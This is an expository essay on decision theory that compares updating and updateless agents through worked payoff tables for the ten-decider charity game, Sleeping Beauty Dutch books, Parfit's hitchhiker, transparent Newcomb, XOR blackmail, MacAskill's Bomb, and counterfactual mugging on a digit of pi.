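Dividing by nine would be easy to justify if the host followed the answer of one decider picked at random. Ana's answer would then count only one time in nine on tails, and if she assumed that it counted, her probability of tails would return to one half. Under the actual rules, however, if the coin lands tails and the other eight deciders say yea, a nay from her costs the charity the full $1,000. Dividing by nine ranks the joint plans correctly, but it does not measure the effect of her own answer.

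### Two stable answers

To find that effect, we can hold the other deciders' answers fixed and keep Ana's probability of 0.9.

| Ana expects any other deciders to say | Value of yea | Value of nay |
|---|---|---|
| Yea | $910 | $70 |
| Nay | $10 | $700 |

Ana's best reply is to say whatever the others say. "All yea" and "all nay" are both stable, and updating does not by itself make her abandon the plan. An updating CDT agent that expects the others to keep saying nay also says nay. Ana switches to yea because she also assumes that the others will switch if she does. An updating EDT agent makes this assumption when it treats its own answer as evidence about theirs.

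If she thinks that each of the others independently says yea with probability p, she expects yea to bring the charity 10 + 900p⁸ dollars and nay to bring it 70 + 630(1 − p)⁸ dollars. Yea is better only if p is above about 0.71. If everyone says yea with exactly that threshold probability, each decider is indifferent between the two answers, so this is a third stable policy. It is much worse than the other two, because the charity receives only about $160 on average, the lowest average possible when everyone uses the same probability.

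If the others' answers are held fixed, Ana prefers the same answer whether or not she updates. Her answer has an effect only if she is a decider, so keeping the prior halves the gap between her two options but doesn't change which is better. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent that updates on tails refuses to pay whatever it expects. The ten-person case is closer to the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20, which also has a worse stable policy in addition to the best one, so it is weaker evidence against updating than it first appears. The deciders need a way to select a joint policy, and their earlier agreement can provide one.

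A commenter compared this to arranging to meet a friend at a pizzeria. On the way you notice a better one two blocks further on, but you go to the one you agreed on because you would rather eat together. Your new information is correct, but going to the better pizzeria by yourself would still be a mistake.

In a comment on *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous Ape in the coat, Jessica Taylor checked whether the two stable answers survive occasional mistakes. She used Yudkowsky's game, where a single "no" from a green room cancels the deal, so one person's answer matters only if everyone else in a green room says yes. Suppose everyone means to say no but says yes 1% of the time. One person's answer then matters with probability 0.01 if two people see green, and 0.01¹⁷ if 18 do. An agent whose answer matters is almost certainly in the two-person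 case, where the deal does harm, so it should say no. If everyone instead says yes 99% of the time, the 18-person case, where the deal does good, dominates, and saying yes is better. Both policies survive occasional mistakes, so those mistakes won't move a group off the wrong one.

The best policy also depends on what happens when the volunteers disagree. A comment on Radford Neal's reply to Ape in the coat's post covers a version in which one "yes" is enough for the deal to go ahead. The best policy is then for everyone who sees green to say yes with a small probability, about 4.5% with Yudkowsky's payoffs. Eighteen people then produce at least one yes 56% of the time and two people only 9% of the time, for an average gain of about $1.09. The policy works because more people see green in the good case, even though no one knows how many others have seen it.

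### Must Ana have two probabilities?

Ape in the coat added a personal bet to the joint decision. In Ana's case, each person would win $10 for guessing the coin right and lose $10 for guessing wrong. Ana should bet on tails, which is worth $8 to her on average, and still say nay. Ape in the coat explained this by giving her two probabilities for tails, 0.9 as a person who might not have been a decider and 0.5 as "a decider", since there is always at least one. Neal objected in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* that this abandons standard probability theory.

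Ana does not need the second number. She uses a probability of 0.9 throughout and takes the bet on tails. If she expects the others to say nay, she also says nay, because nay is worth $700 and yea only $10. Psy-Kosh took a similar view in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, that the update is right but the payout rule can make the correct choice look like one made by someone who never updated.

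### Armstrong's linked decisions

If Ana takes the others' answers as given and has no agreement to rely on, she cannot choose between the two stable policies. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) proposes a method that selects the answer directly. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. If identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will decide alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will decide differently, both defect, which makes the belief false.

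An agent following anthropic decision theory looks for a self-confirming linking with any agent that would adopt it too. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world. In the ten-person case, the linking is "all deciders answer alike", and an outsider gives heads and tails one half each. The expected value is then $550 for yea and $700 for nay, so every decider says nay.

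| | Holds the others' answers fixed | Assumes that deciders answer alike |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to 0.9 | Yea and nay both stable | Yea, $910 against $700 |
| Keeps the prior | Yea and nay both stable | Nay, $700 against $550 |

As the table shows, linking is not enough, because deciders who link and also update all say yea. Armstrong's agent does well because it also keeps the prior, and he describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. An outside observer who knows only that somebody is a decider gives tails a probability of one half, but one who picked Ana in advance and then heard that she is a decider would give it 0.9. Armstrong's principle that agents can commit themselves to a future decision supports using one half here, since the ten would have committed to nay.

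Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, argues that writers on these problems pay too much attention to probabilities and too little to whether agents regard their decisions as linked, and that a choice also depends on how much responsibility an agent takes for a joint decision. In Ana's case, for example, a decider who assigns tails a probability of 0.9 and takes one-ninth of the responsibility on tails compares $110 with $140, while one who assigns it 0.5 and takes full responsibility compares $550 with $700. The ratio is the same, so nobody could tell from Ana's answer which of these two views she held.

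Agents can be linked without being identical. Armstrong imagines a coupon that pays £1 if a coin landed tails, offered to one agent on heads and two on tails, where each agent has an even chance of valuing it at 5p more than its face value. The two agents can assume they will decide alike at prices below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices, an agent that made this assumption would buy the coupon if it liked it and refuse if it didn't, so the assumption could turn out false. Agents with conflicting goals would also need an agreed way to divide their gains, which the theory doesn't provide. Dai's two copies share a goal, but they shouldn't assume they will decide alike, because they have to give different answers.

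### Should the plan give way?

One could instead accept both the update and the linking, and conclude that Ana should say yea. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* supports this by arguing that rules for updating on one's own position are justified independently, as rules of belief, so an awkward result when they are combined with EDT does not refute them. The argument is stronger for Ana, because nobody disputes her update. Given everything she now knows, a joint yea would bring the charity more than a joint nay. The plan dates from when she knew less, and people normally revise such plans.

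Ana has learned something, but the group has not, because it was certain from the start that somebody would hear "you are a decider" and would then find yea attractive. Ten people who all expected to reason this way would give up as much as $150 of the expected donation to bind themselves to nay. After the messages, deciders and non-deciders also disagree about what the deciders should say, although they started with the same probabilities and still have the same goal. Someone who defends yea can accept all this, since people with different evidence often disagree, but must also accept a lower average donation.

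*SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* makes that loss harder to accept. Omega separates a million people and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks everyone to choose H or T, and the world survives if they all choose H. On tails, it asks one person at random, and the world survives if that person chooses T. Anyone asked should believe that the coin landed heads, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, and if everyone would choose alike, H seems almost certain to save the world. But a policy of choosing H saves the world one time in 1,000, while a policy of choosing T saves it 999 times. The post calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging", because choosing T helps mostly in histories that the agent's observation makes very unlikely.

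The comparison with the mugging is fair for an agent that links its choice to everyone else's and then updates. To choose T, such an agent has to care about histories in which Omega asked someone else. A causal agent that updates can choose T without caring about those histories. If it expects the others to choose T, choosing H would achieve nothing on heads, where the choice has to be unanimous, and would destroy the world on tails.

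### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The same questions about counting come up when one person makes the decision more than once. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. She knows the rules but can't tell which day it is when she wakes. Halfers think she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, while thirders think she should give it 1/3. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that if Beauty dreams, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 while asleep and less than 1/2 once the experimenters wake her.

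At each awakening, Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon that costs x pounds and pays £1 on tails. If all her profits go to a single cause, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to 67p, as if she were a thirder. If she cares instead about the average profit of her waking selves, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay up to 50p, as if she were a halfer. The host's donation resembles the second case because it happens once, no matter how many people take part in the decision.

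This makes it risky to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) warns that strange choices may have causes unrelated to the agent's beliefs. For what he calls additive games, he shows that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the expected payout judged in advance, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not.

Philosophers have also tried to settle the dispute with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 on tails. At each awakening she can pay 10 for a ticket worth 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers each price fair. If she buys every ticket, heads costs her 15 and wins her 10, and tails wins her 15 and costs her 10 twice,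 so she loses 5 either way. (Slightly better prices would make her strictly prefer to buy.)

A halfer who follows EDT refuses the tickets on heads because she counts the loss on tails twice, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's repeated bet. Briggs (2009) generalised this in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, arguing that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. This follows from how much weight each Beauty gives to tails, relative to heads, when she considers a bet she will be offered at every awakening.

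| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Thirder | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Tails brings two bets and heads brings one, so tails should get twice the weight of heads. A causal thirder gets this factor of two from her probabilities, and an evidential halfer gets it from assuming that she bets twice. A causal halfer leaves it out and an evidential thirder counts it twice, so both face a sure loss. The evidential thirder, for example, would accept a bet on Sunday in which she wins 2.6 on heads and loses 2.4 on tails, and a bet at each awakening in which she wins 1 on tails and loses 3 on heads. Together, these bets lose her 0.4 however the coin lands.

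Dutch book arguments are fair only if the bookmaker has no information that Beauty lacks. In Hitchcock's example of an unfair one, a thirder pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 on heads and 20 on Monday for a ticket worth 30 on tails, so she loses 5 however the coin lands. But the bookmaker must know that it is Monday to offer the second ticket only then. If Beauty knew of this rule, she could infer the day from the offer. She would then return to a probability of one half and decline the ticket.

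*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that these losses do not make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by rejecting CDT for this problem, so Hitchcock's bets no longer threaten their position.

### Conitzer's white and black rooms

Briggs's argument assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In any white or black room, she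 can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| | Tuesday grey | Tuesday opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

In a white room, both halfers and thirders give "opposite" a probability of 2/3. Three equally likely histories include a white room, each exactly once, and two of them have rooms of opposite colours. A causal agent values the second ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential agent takes buying in a white room as a sign that she would also buy in a black one, since nothing favours either colour. She values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, so she buys all the tickets and loses 2.

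Beauty's mistake resembles Ana's. In a white room, she has ruled out the history with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday. That is the only history in which buying in a black room loses money, so she counts the gains from buying in black rooms and leaves out the losses. Under the prior, buying in both colours is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. An agent that links the two rooms but keeps the prior refuses the second ticket, so the loss comes from the combination of linking and updating.

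An evidential agent could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. He adds that the experimenters could tell Beauty that room colour has no influence on how her brain makes decisions.

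The problem also arises without amnesia. Conitzer replaces the two coloured rooms with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and cannot communicate. Either one of them wakes or both do, and each would buy the losing ticket for the same reason Beauty did. He is more cautious about calling a pair of people irrational than a single person, because rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can also bring about an outcome they both dislike. But White and Black, like the ten people trying to help the charity, share a goal, which the players in a prisoner's dilemma do not.

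## Predictors who act on what the agent would do

In counterfactual mugging and in the game with ten volunteers, a coin determines what each person observes, and the agent's policy only affects the payoffs. Some predictors also use their forecast to decide what the agent will see. The probability of an observation then depends on the policy, which violates the first of the four assumptions under which updating and planning agree. An agent that takes its observation as given ignores how its policy affects whether it sees that observation.

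### Parfit's hitchhiker

A man is dying in the desert with no money on him. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he would pay, and she takes him only if she thinks he would. The case comes from Derek Parfit. The amounts come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who count death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000.

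| Policy on reaching the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescue, −$1,000 | No rescue, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | No rescue, −$1,000,000 | Rescue, $0 | −$990,000 |

In the city, an updating agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. Under CDT it refuses to pay, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT it also refuses, because although paying would be good evidence that the driver expected payment, the agent already knows that she drove it to the city. An agent that can foresee this reasoning while still in the desert can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it there.

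Agents using UDT1.0 or UDT1.1 pay, because paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and refusing has one of −$990,000. Paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half of the time.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Her forecast does not depend on what the agent would do on seeing B empty. Without this restriction, an agent could falsify any forecast by leaving A behind only when B was empty.

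Suppose again that she is right 99% of the time.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

An updating agent that sees $1,000,000 in B takes both boxes, whether it follows CDT or EDT, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. It also takes both when B is empty, so its policy is worth $11,000. UDT1.1 adopts the policy in the top row. UDT1.0 also leaves A behind when B is full, whatever it expects to do when B is empty. If q is the probability that it would take both boxes when B is empty, then leaving A behind when B is full is worth 990,000 + 10q dollars, and taking both is worth 10,010 + 990q dollars.

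A CDT agent takes both boxes in both the ordinary and the transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would rather not see what the boxes contain. If it could wear a blindfold, and the predictor allowed for this, it would face the ordinary problem, with an expected $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because they think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

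They also argue that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death while the other draws attention to the money left behind, and because refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved your life. But if gratitude explains why paying her seems right, the hitchhiker problem is weaker evidence for UDT, because a CDT agent that cared enough about repaying her would also pay.

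### A letter about termites

In XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, the policy again affects what the agent sees, but CDT and EDT disagree. A homeowner's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to put right. A predictor who is always honest and never wrong finds out whether the house has termites and forecasts how the owner would respond to a letter asking for $100. In the letter, she writes that exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. She sends it only if this is so. ("XOR" is the logician's term for one or the other but not both.)

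| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$10,000 | Letter, −$100 | −$199 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$10,000 | No letter, $0 | −$100 |

The owner's policy affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. If the house has termites, the owner loses $10,000 under either policy. If it doesn't, an owner who would pay loses $100 and one who would refuse loses nothing, so UDT refuses.

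An updating CDT agent refuses too. If it assigns probability t to termites after reading the letter, it expects to lose 10,000t + 100 dollars by paying and 10,000t dollars by refusing, so refusing is $100 better whatever t is. An updating EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying means there are no termites and it loses $100, while refusing means there are termites and it loses $10,000.

Updating alone therefore does not determine what an agent does in these problems. In the desert and in front of the transparent boxes, both updating agents choose the worse policy. When the letter arrives, the updating CDT agent chooses the better one, because it ignores correlations that its act does not cause. The correlation that misleads EDT exists only among owners who have received a letter, of whom the payers never have termites and the refusers always do. Across all houses, owners who would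 pay have termites as often as those who would refuse, so an EDT agent that kept its prior and conditioned only on "I would pay if I received a letter" would learn nothing about whether its house has termites, and would refuse.

Defenders of EDT often argue that an agent who knows its own motives has nothing more to learn from its act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an EDT agent pays here even if it knows itself perfectly and already expects to pay. EDT also recommends paying when the predictor is slightly unreliable. If her forecast is right 99% of the time, an owner with a letter has an even chance of termites if he refuses and about one chance in 10,000 if he pays.

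### Acts with probability zero

Even with a perfect predictor, an owner who has received the letter can suppose either act without contradiction. In the transparent Newcomb problem, however, a perfect predictor fills box B only if the agent will leave A behind, so an agent that sees B full can rule out taking A. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that asking what the agent should do then makes no sense, strictly speaking.

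The difficulty is also mathematical. To evaluate taking both boxes, an updating EDT agent needs the average utility of the histories in which B is full and it takes both. Their total probability is zero, so the average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The version of EDT in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper leaves out any act with probability zero, so the agent takes only B, the only act left. They add that such an agent takes $1 instead of $100 if it is certain that it will do so. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of their paper, Schwarz rejects this treatment. He notes that many philosophers allow probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and he sees no reason to rank any number above an undefined value.

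Abram Demski explains in *CDT=EDT=UDT* why the problem remains even if the agent occasionally chooses at random, so that every act has some probability. A perfect predictor foresees the random choices too, so the agent sees a full box only when it will in fact leave A behind. It therefore never gets evidence about what happens if it takes both on seeing a full box, and experience can't correct it, whether it believes this would be wonderful or catastrophic. If it believes that taking both would be wonderful, it sees a full box only when it is about to leave A behind by chance. In its record, it always leaves A behind on seeing a full box, though it would normally take both.

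Another approach is to make the predictor slightly fallible. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, the driver in the desert draws a number from 1 to 10,000. She takes anyone if it is 1 and otherwise judges perfectly. A man who would refuse to pay can then reach the city, so it makes sense to speak of his choice there. But an agent may have good reason to treat a perfect driver differently from one who sometimes errs, and this approach covers only the fallible driver.

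The post's own solution is to treat the agent as a map from inputs to acts. A man who never pays can't be in the city if the driver is perfect, but his decision procedure still has an output for the input "you are in the city". Her forecast is about that output. The expected utility of a policy π is then a sum over complete histories h:

EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × U(h)

Under "refuse", the driver leaves the man in the desert, and the sum is −$1,000,000. Under "pay", it is −$1,000. What the man would do in the city affects the sum for refusing, even though he never gets there, and the calculation never divides by the probability of arriving. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the same method gives $1,000,000 for taking only the million-dollar box when it is full and $1,000 for always taking both boxes. The post's author later noticed that UDT already worked in much the same way.

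This removes the conflict between the act and the observation, but the agent still needs P(h | π) for policies it won't adopt. An agent that knows its own program might be able to prove which policy the program selects. To consider a different policy, it would have to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good model of how to reason from one. He also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output in one problem may assume that its outputs in other problems stay the same. In the three cases here, the agent doesn't have to answer these questions because the problem descriptions specify what the predictor does for each policy. An agent without that information would have to answer them itself.

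### Who gets the benefit

Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent that reasons updatelessly does better in the situation it is in. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. If it treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes and finds that the predictor expected this. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in when it chooses.

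The distinction is more precise if we compare policies in each state of the world that the agent cannot influence. With a perfect driver, the hitchhiker's problem has only one such state, in which the man who would pay is $999,000 better off. In XOR blackmail, the owner who would refuse does equally well if there are termites and $100 better if there aren't. In both problems, the best policy does at least as well as the alternative in every state. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that would pay is $10,000 better off on heads but $100 worse off on tails. Fallible predictors introduce some losses of this kind in the other problems too. One time in a hundred, the driver leaves behind a man who would have paid, though she would have taken him if he were the kind who refuses.

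The hitchhiker gets the benefit himself, but he already has it when he pays. The case is all-upside if we count his whole journey, since paying costs him $1,000 and saves his life. If we count only what is still to come when he reaches the cash machine, paying just costs him $1,000.

Demski thinks the two kinds of case may need different mechanisms. A theory can capture the all-upside gains without the mixed ones, and he expects it could do so with fairly objective guarantees. The value of a mixed gain depends on the agent's prior, so he expects more compromise in those cases. He doubts that any natural theory would capture the mixed gains but miss the all-upside ones.

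### Choosing what one can see to be worse

Critics object that an agent should not choose an act when it can see that another would leave it better off. Schwarz imagines a man who can keep a ruinous secret from coming out by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man knows he will never be in such a situation again. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends that he refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane", because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

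Whether an updateless agent refuses depends on the numbers. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, exposure costs $1,000,000 and silence costs $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay, and with probability e threatens an agent who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, so an updateless agent refuses only if e is below one in 1,000. If silence costs only $1, e must be below one in a million. CDT and EDT agents that update on the threat pay in either case.

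Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Among people looking at two transparent boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more, whether box B is full or empty. FDT agents do better only if we count how their dispositions affect which problems they face. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many problems, however they arose.

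He adds that the engineer could give a CDT agent different preferences instead. If it has enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, it will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who can predict this will leave it alone. It would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. His proposal accounts for much of what people admire in someone who resists blackmail, without requiring that person to choose what they think is worse.

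Two further cases keep the structure of the hitchhiker's problem but make the act that corresponds to paying less attractive. In Schwarz's *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather live in misery than not exist. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children to secure his existence, even though he already exists. The father plays the driver's role, but he made no prediction and only followed the same theory.

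The other case comes from *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). A predictor wakes a sleeper only if she expects that he will cut off his own leg thirty years later, and she is right 99.9% of the time. Judged by the prior, being willing to cut off the leg is the better policy unless losing it would cancel about 99.9% of the value of waking. Few people would feel bound to go through with it. People's willingness to pay the driver may depend a good deal on the price being small and the debt recent.

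### The bomb

In *Bomb*, a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent could lose her life. She is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor left a note saying she put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. If the predictor had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

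Updating CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left and so violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

Whether UDT takes Left depends on whether the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, which the story doesn't specify. In MacAskill's version, the predictor simulated the agent, and a commenter under his post asked whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, it would have taken Left, as anyone would, so the real bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT takes Right. The conflict arises only if the predictor forecast the agent's response to a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the case this way. The table assumes that an agent who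 finds Left empty takes it.

| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, $0 | Bomb, death |
| Take Right | Bomb, −$100 | No bomb, $0 |

Taking Left is ex ante optimal unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that considers it worse than losing any finite amount of money would take Right, even when choosing by its prior.

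An agent that would take Left and finds a bomb there learns that its policy has failed, which was extremely unlikely, whereas a hitchhiker who would pay and finds himself in the city learns that his policy worked. The agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

### The price of a policy

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compared an objection to taking Left with a gambler's complaint about losing a bet that had excellent odds. He argued that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents on everything that could happen to them under that account. *Bomb* mentions a predictor and an error rate, so it includes the histories without a bomb. If the story contained only a bomb and a $100 charge, UDT would take Right.

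MacAskill thought the prior was a poor standard. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that she should still choose avocado if she goes by her prior. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what she learns. "Hummus if I turn out to prefer it" has a higher expected utility by the prior than "avocado whatever I learn". Planning and updating agree here, as they do in the example of the umbrella and the weather forecast, so the sandwich example doesn't count against UDT.

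The comparison with gambling is less convincing. A gambler who has lost usually has no choice left, while the agent in front of the bomb still has one. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying. We would normally say he should pay, but he owes the money to someone, whereas the predictor is dead and nobody gains if the agent burns.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives the predictor a motive. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs him money, so he first predicts how each company will respond. He almost never attacks a company that would refuse, but when he mispredicts and attacks one, it loses its data. The post describes that loss as "the price of a policy". Firms and governments that refuse to pay ransoms accept the same kind of loss, but unlike the last person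 in the universe, they usually expect to face other extortionists later.

Game theorists have a standard that supports each side of this dispute. One requires a strategy to be optimal for the game as a whole, as taking Left is in *Bomb*. A stricter one, subgame perfection, requires a player's strategy to be the best available from every point in the game, including points that the strategy makes unlikely. Demski noted that a CDT agent meets this stricter standard when it takes Right. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" does not settle which side is correct.

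MacAskill says that, by CDT's own standard, it can be right to become a person who resists blackmail and still be wrong to resist on a particular occasion. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* comes close to this view. It proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and describes taking Left as loyalty to that commitment. On this account, the act need not be rational when the time comes. Like resolute choice in counterfactual mugging, it gives no reason to act to someone who never made the commitment.

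A 2025 defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, rejects the premise that the agent can see that Left is worse. The predictor simulated the agent, and the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note, so the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the real Left box empty. The post compares this to waking in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss, and finding a box that yields $10,000 on heads and a $100 fine on tails, the same stakes as in counterfactual mugging. Asking whether to take the box on tails would be pointless, because nobody in the room can tell how the coin landed. The odds are more lopsided in *Bomb*. If the agent would take Left, her simulation sees a bomb every time, but the real agent sees one only once in a trillion trillion runs.

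A commenter under the post changed the case so that the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating her. FDT still seems to recommend Left, but the agent now has no particular reason to think she might be simulated. The defence therefore relies on the simulation, which FDT doesn't need in order to recommend Left.

It also assumes that the agent cares what happens to her real counterpart. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw described an agent who cares only about herself. If she is simulated, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so she loses nothing by taking Right. If she is real, taking Right saves her life. UDT cannot represent such preferences directly, because it assigns utilities to complete histories without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even this agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind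 herself to taking Left. They agreed that if she had not bound herself, it would be rational for her to take Right.

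## The same wager on a mathematical fact

An agent that pays Omega after tails, or takes the box with the bomb, acts for the sake of histories that could have happened but didn't. In September 2009, Vladimir Nesov posed a version in which the alternative history is impossible. His post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that this digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even.

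Before calculating the digit, an agent has no reason to favour odd or even, so it gives each a probability of one half. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. After calculating, the agent knows that the digit is even and that paying only loses $100. The coin could have landed heads without contradiction, but an odd 10,000th digit would be a contradiction. To follow its earlier policy, the agent must keep giving weight to a gain in a situation it has proved impossible.

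Nesov thought this should not matter. He suggested treating the index of the digit, here 10,000, as the random element in place of the coin. About half of all digits are even, and an agent asked about many of them would profit from paying. That is a good reason to pay if Omega picked the index at random, but a weaker one for a wager on one particular digit.

### What Omega has to work out

If the digit is odd, as the 10,001st is, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Nesov pictured the agent as a program that calculates the digit in one step and acts on the result in later steps. Omega replaces the result with "even" and runs the later steps. Omega doesn't have to assume any false arithmetic, because the edited program is an ordinary program, different from the original.

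Without the edit, an agent could avoid paying and still collect. The table gives the value of three policies when odd and even are equally likely.

| Policy | Omega runs the agent unedited | Omega changes the result to "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the calculation returns | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if it returns "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays only on "odd" keeps its $100 when the digit is even. When the digit is odd, an unedited copy calculates the digit and pays, which earns the original $10,000. In an early discussion of the wager, one participant saw no reason to avoid using the calculation, since the agent wins either way, but editing the copy removes that advantage.

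But it is not always clear what Omega should edit. A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the wager were about whether 0 is even, and how Omega would work out what he would do if 0 were odd. Nesov answered that an agent's knowledge of a remote digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can isolate, while the parity of small numbers affects almost everything the agent thinks. He regarded the parity case as harder but not different in kind. Commenters on the post also discussed what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing long multiplication in decimal would get 38, but there is no obvious answer for someone multiplying in binary. What follows from a mathematical falsehood seems to depend on how the agent calculates.

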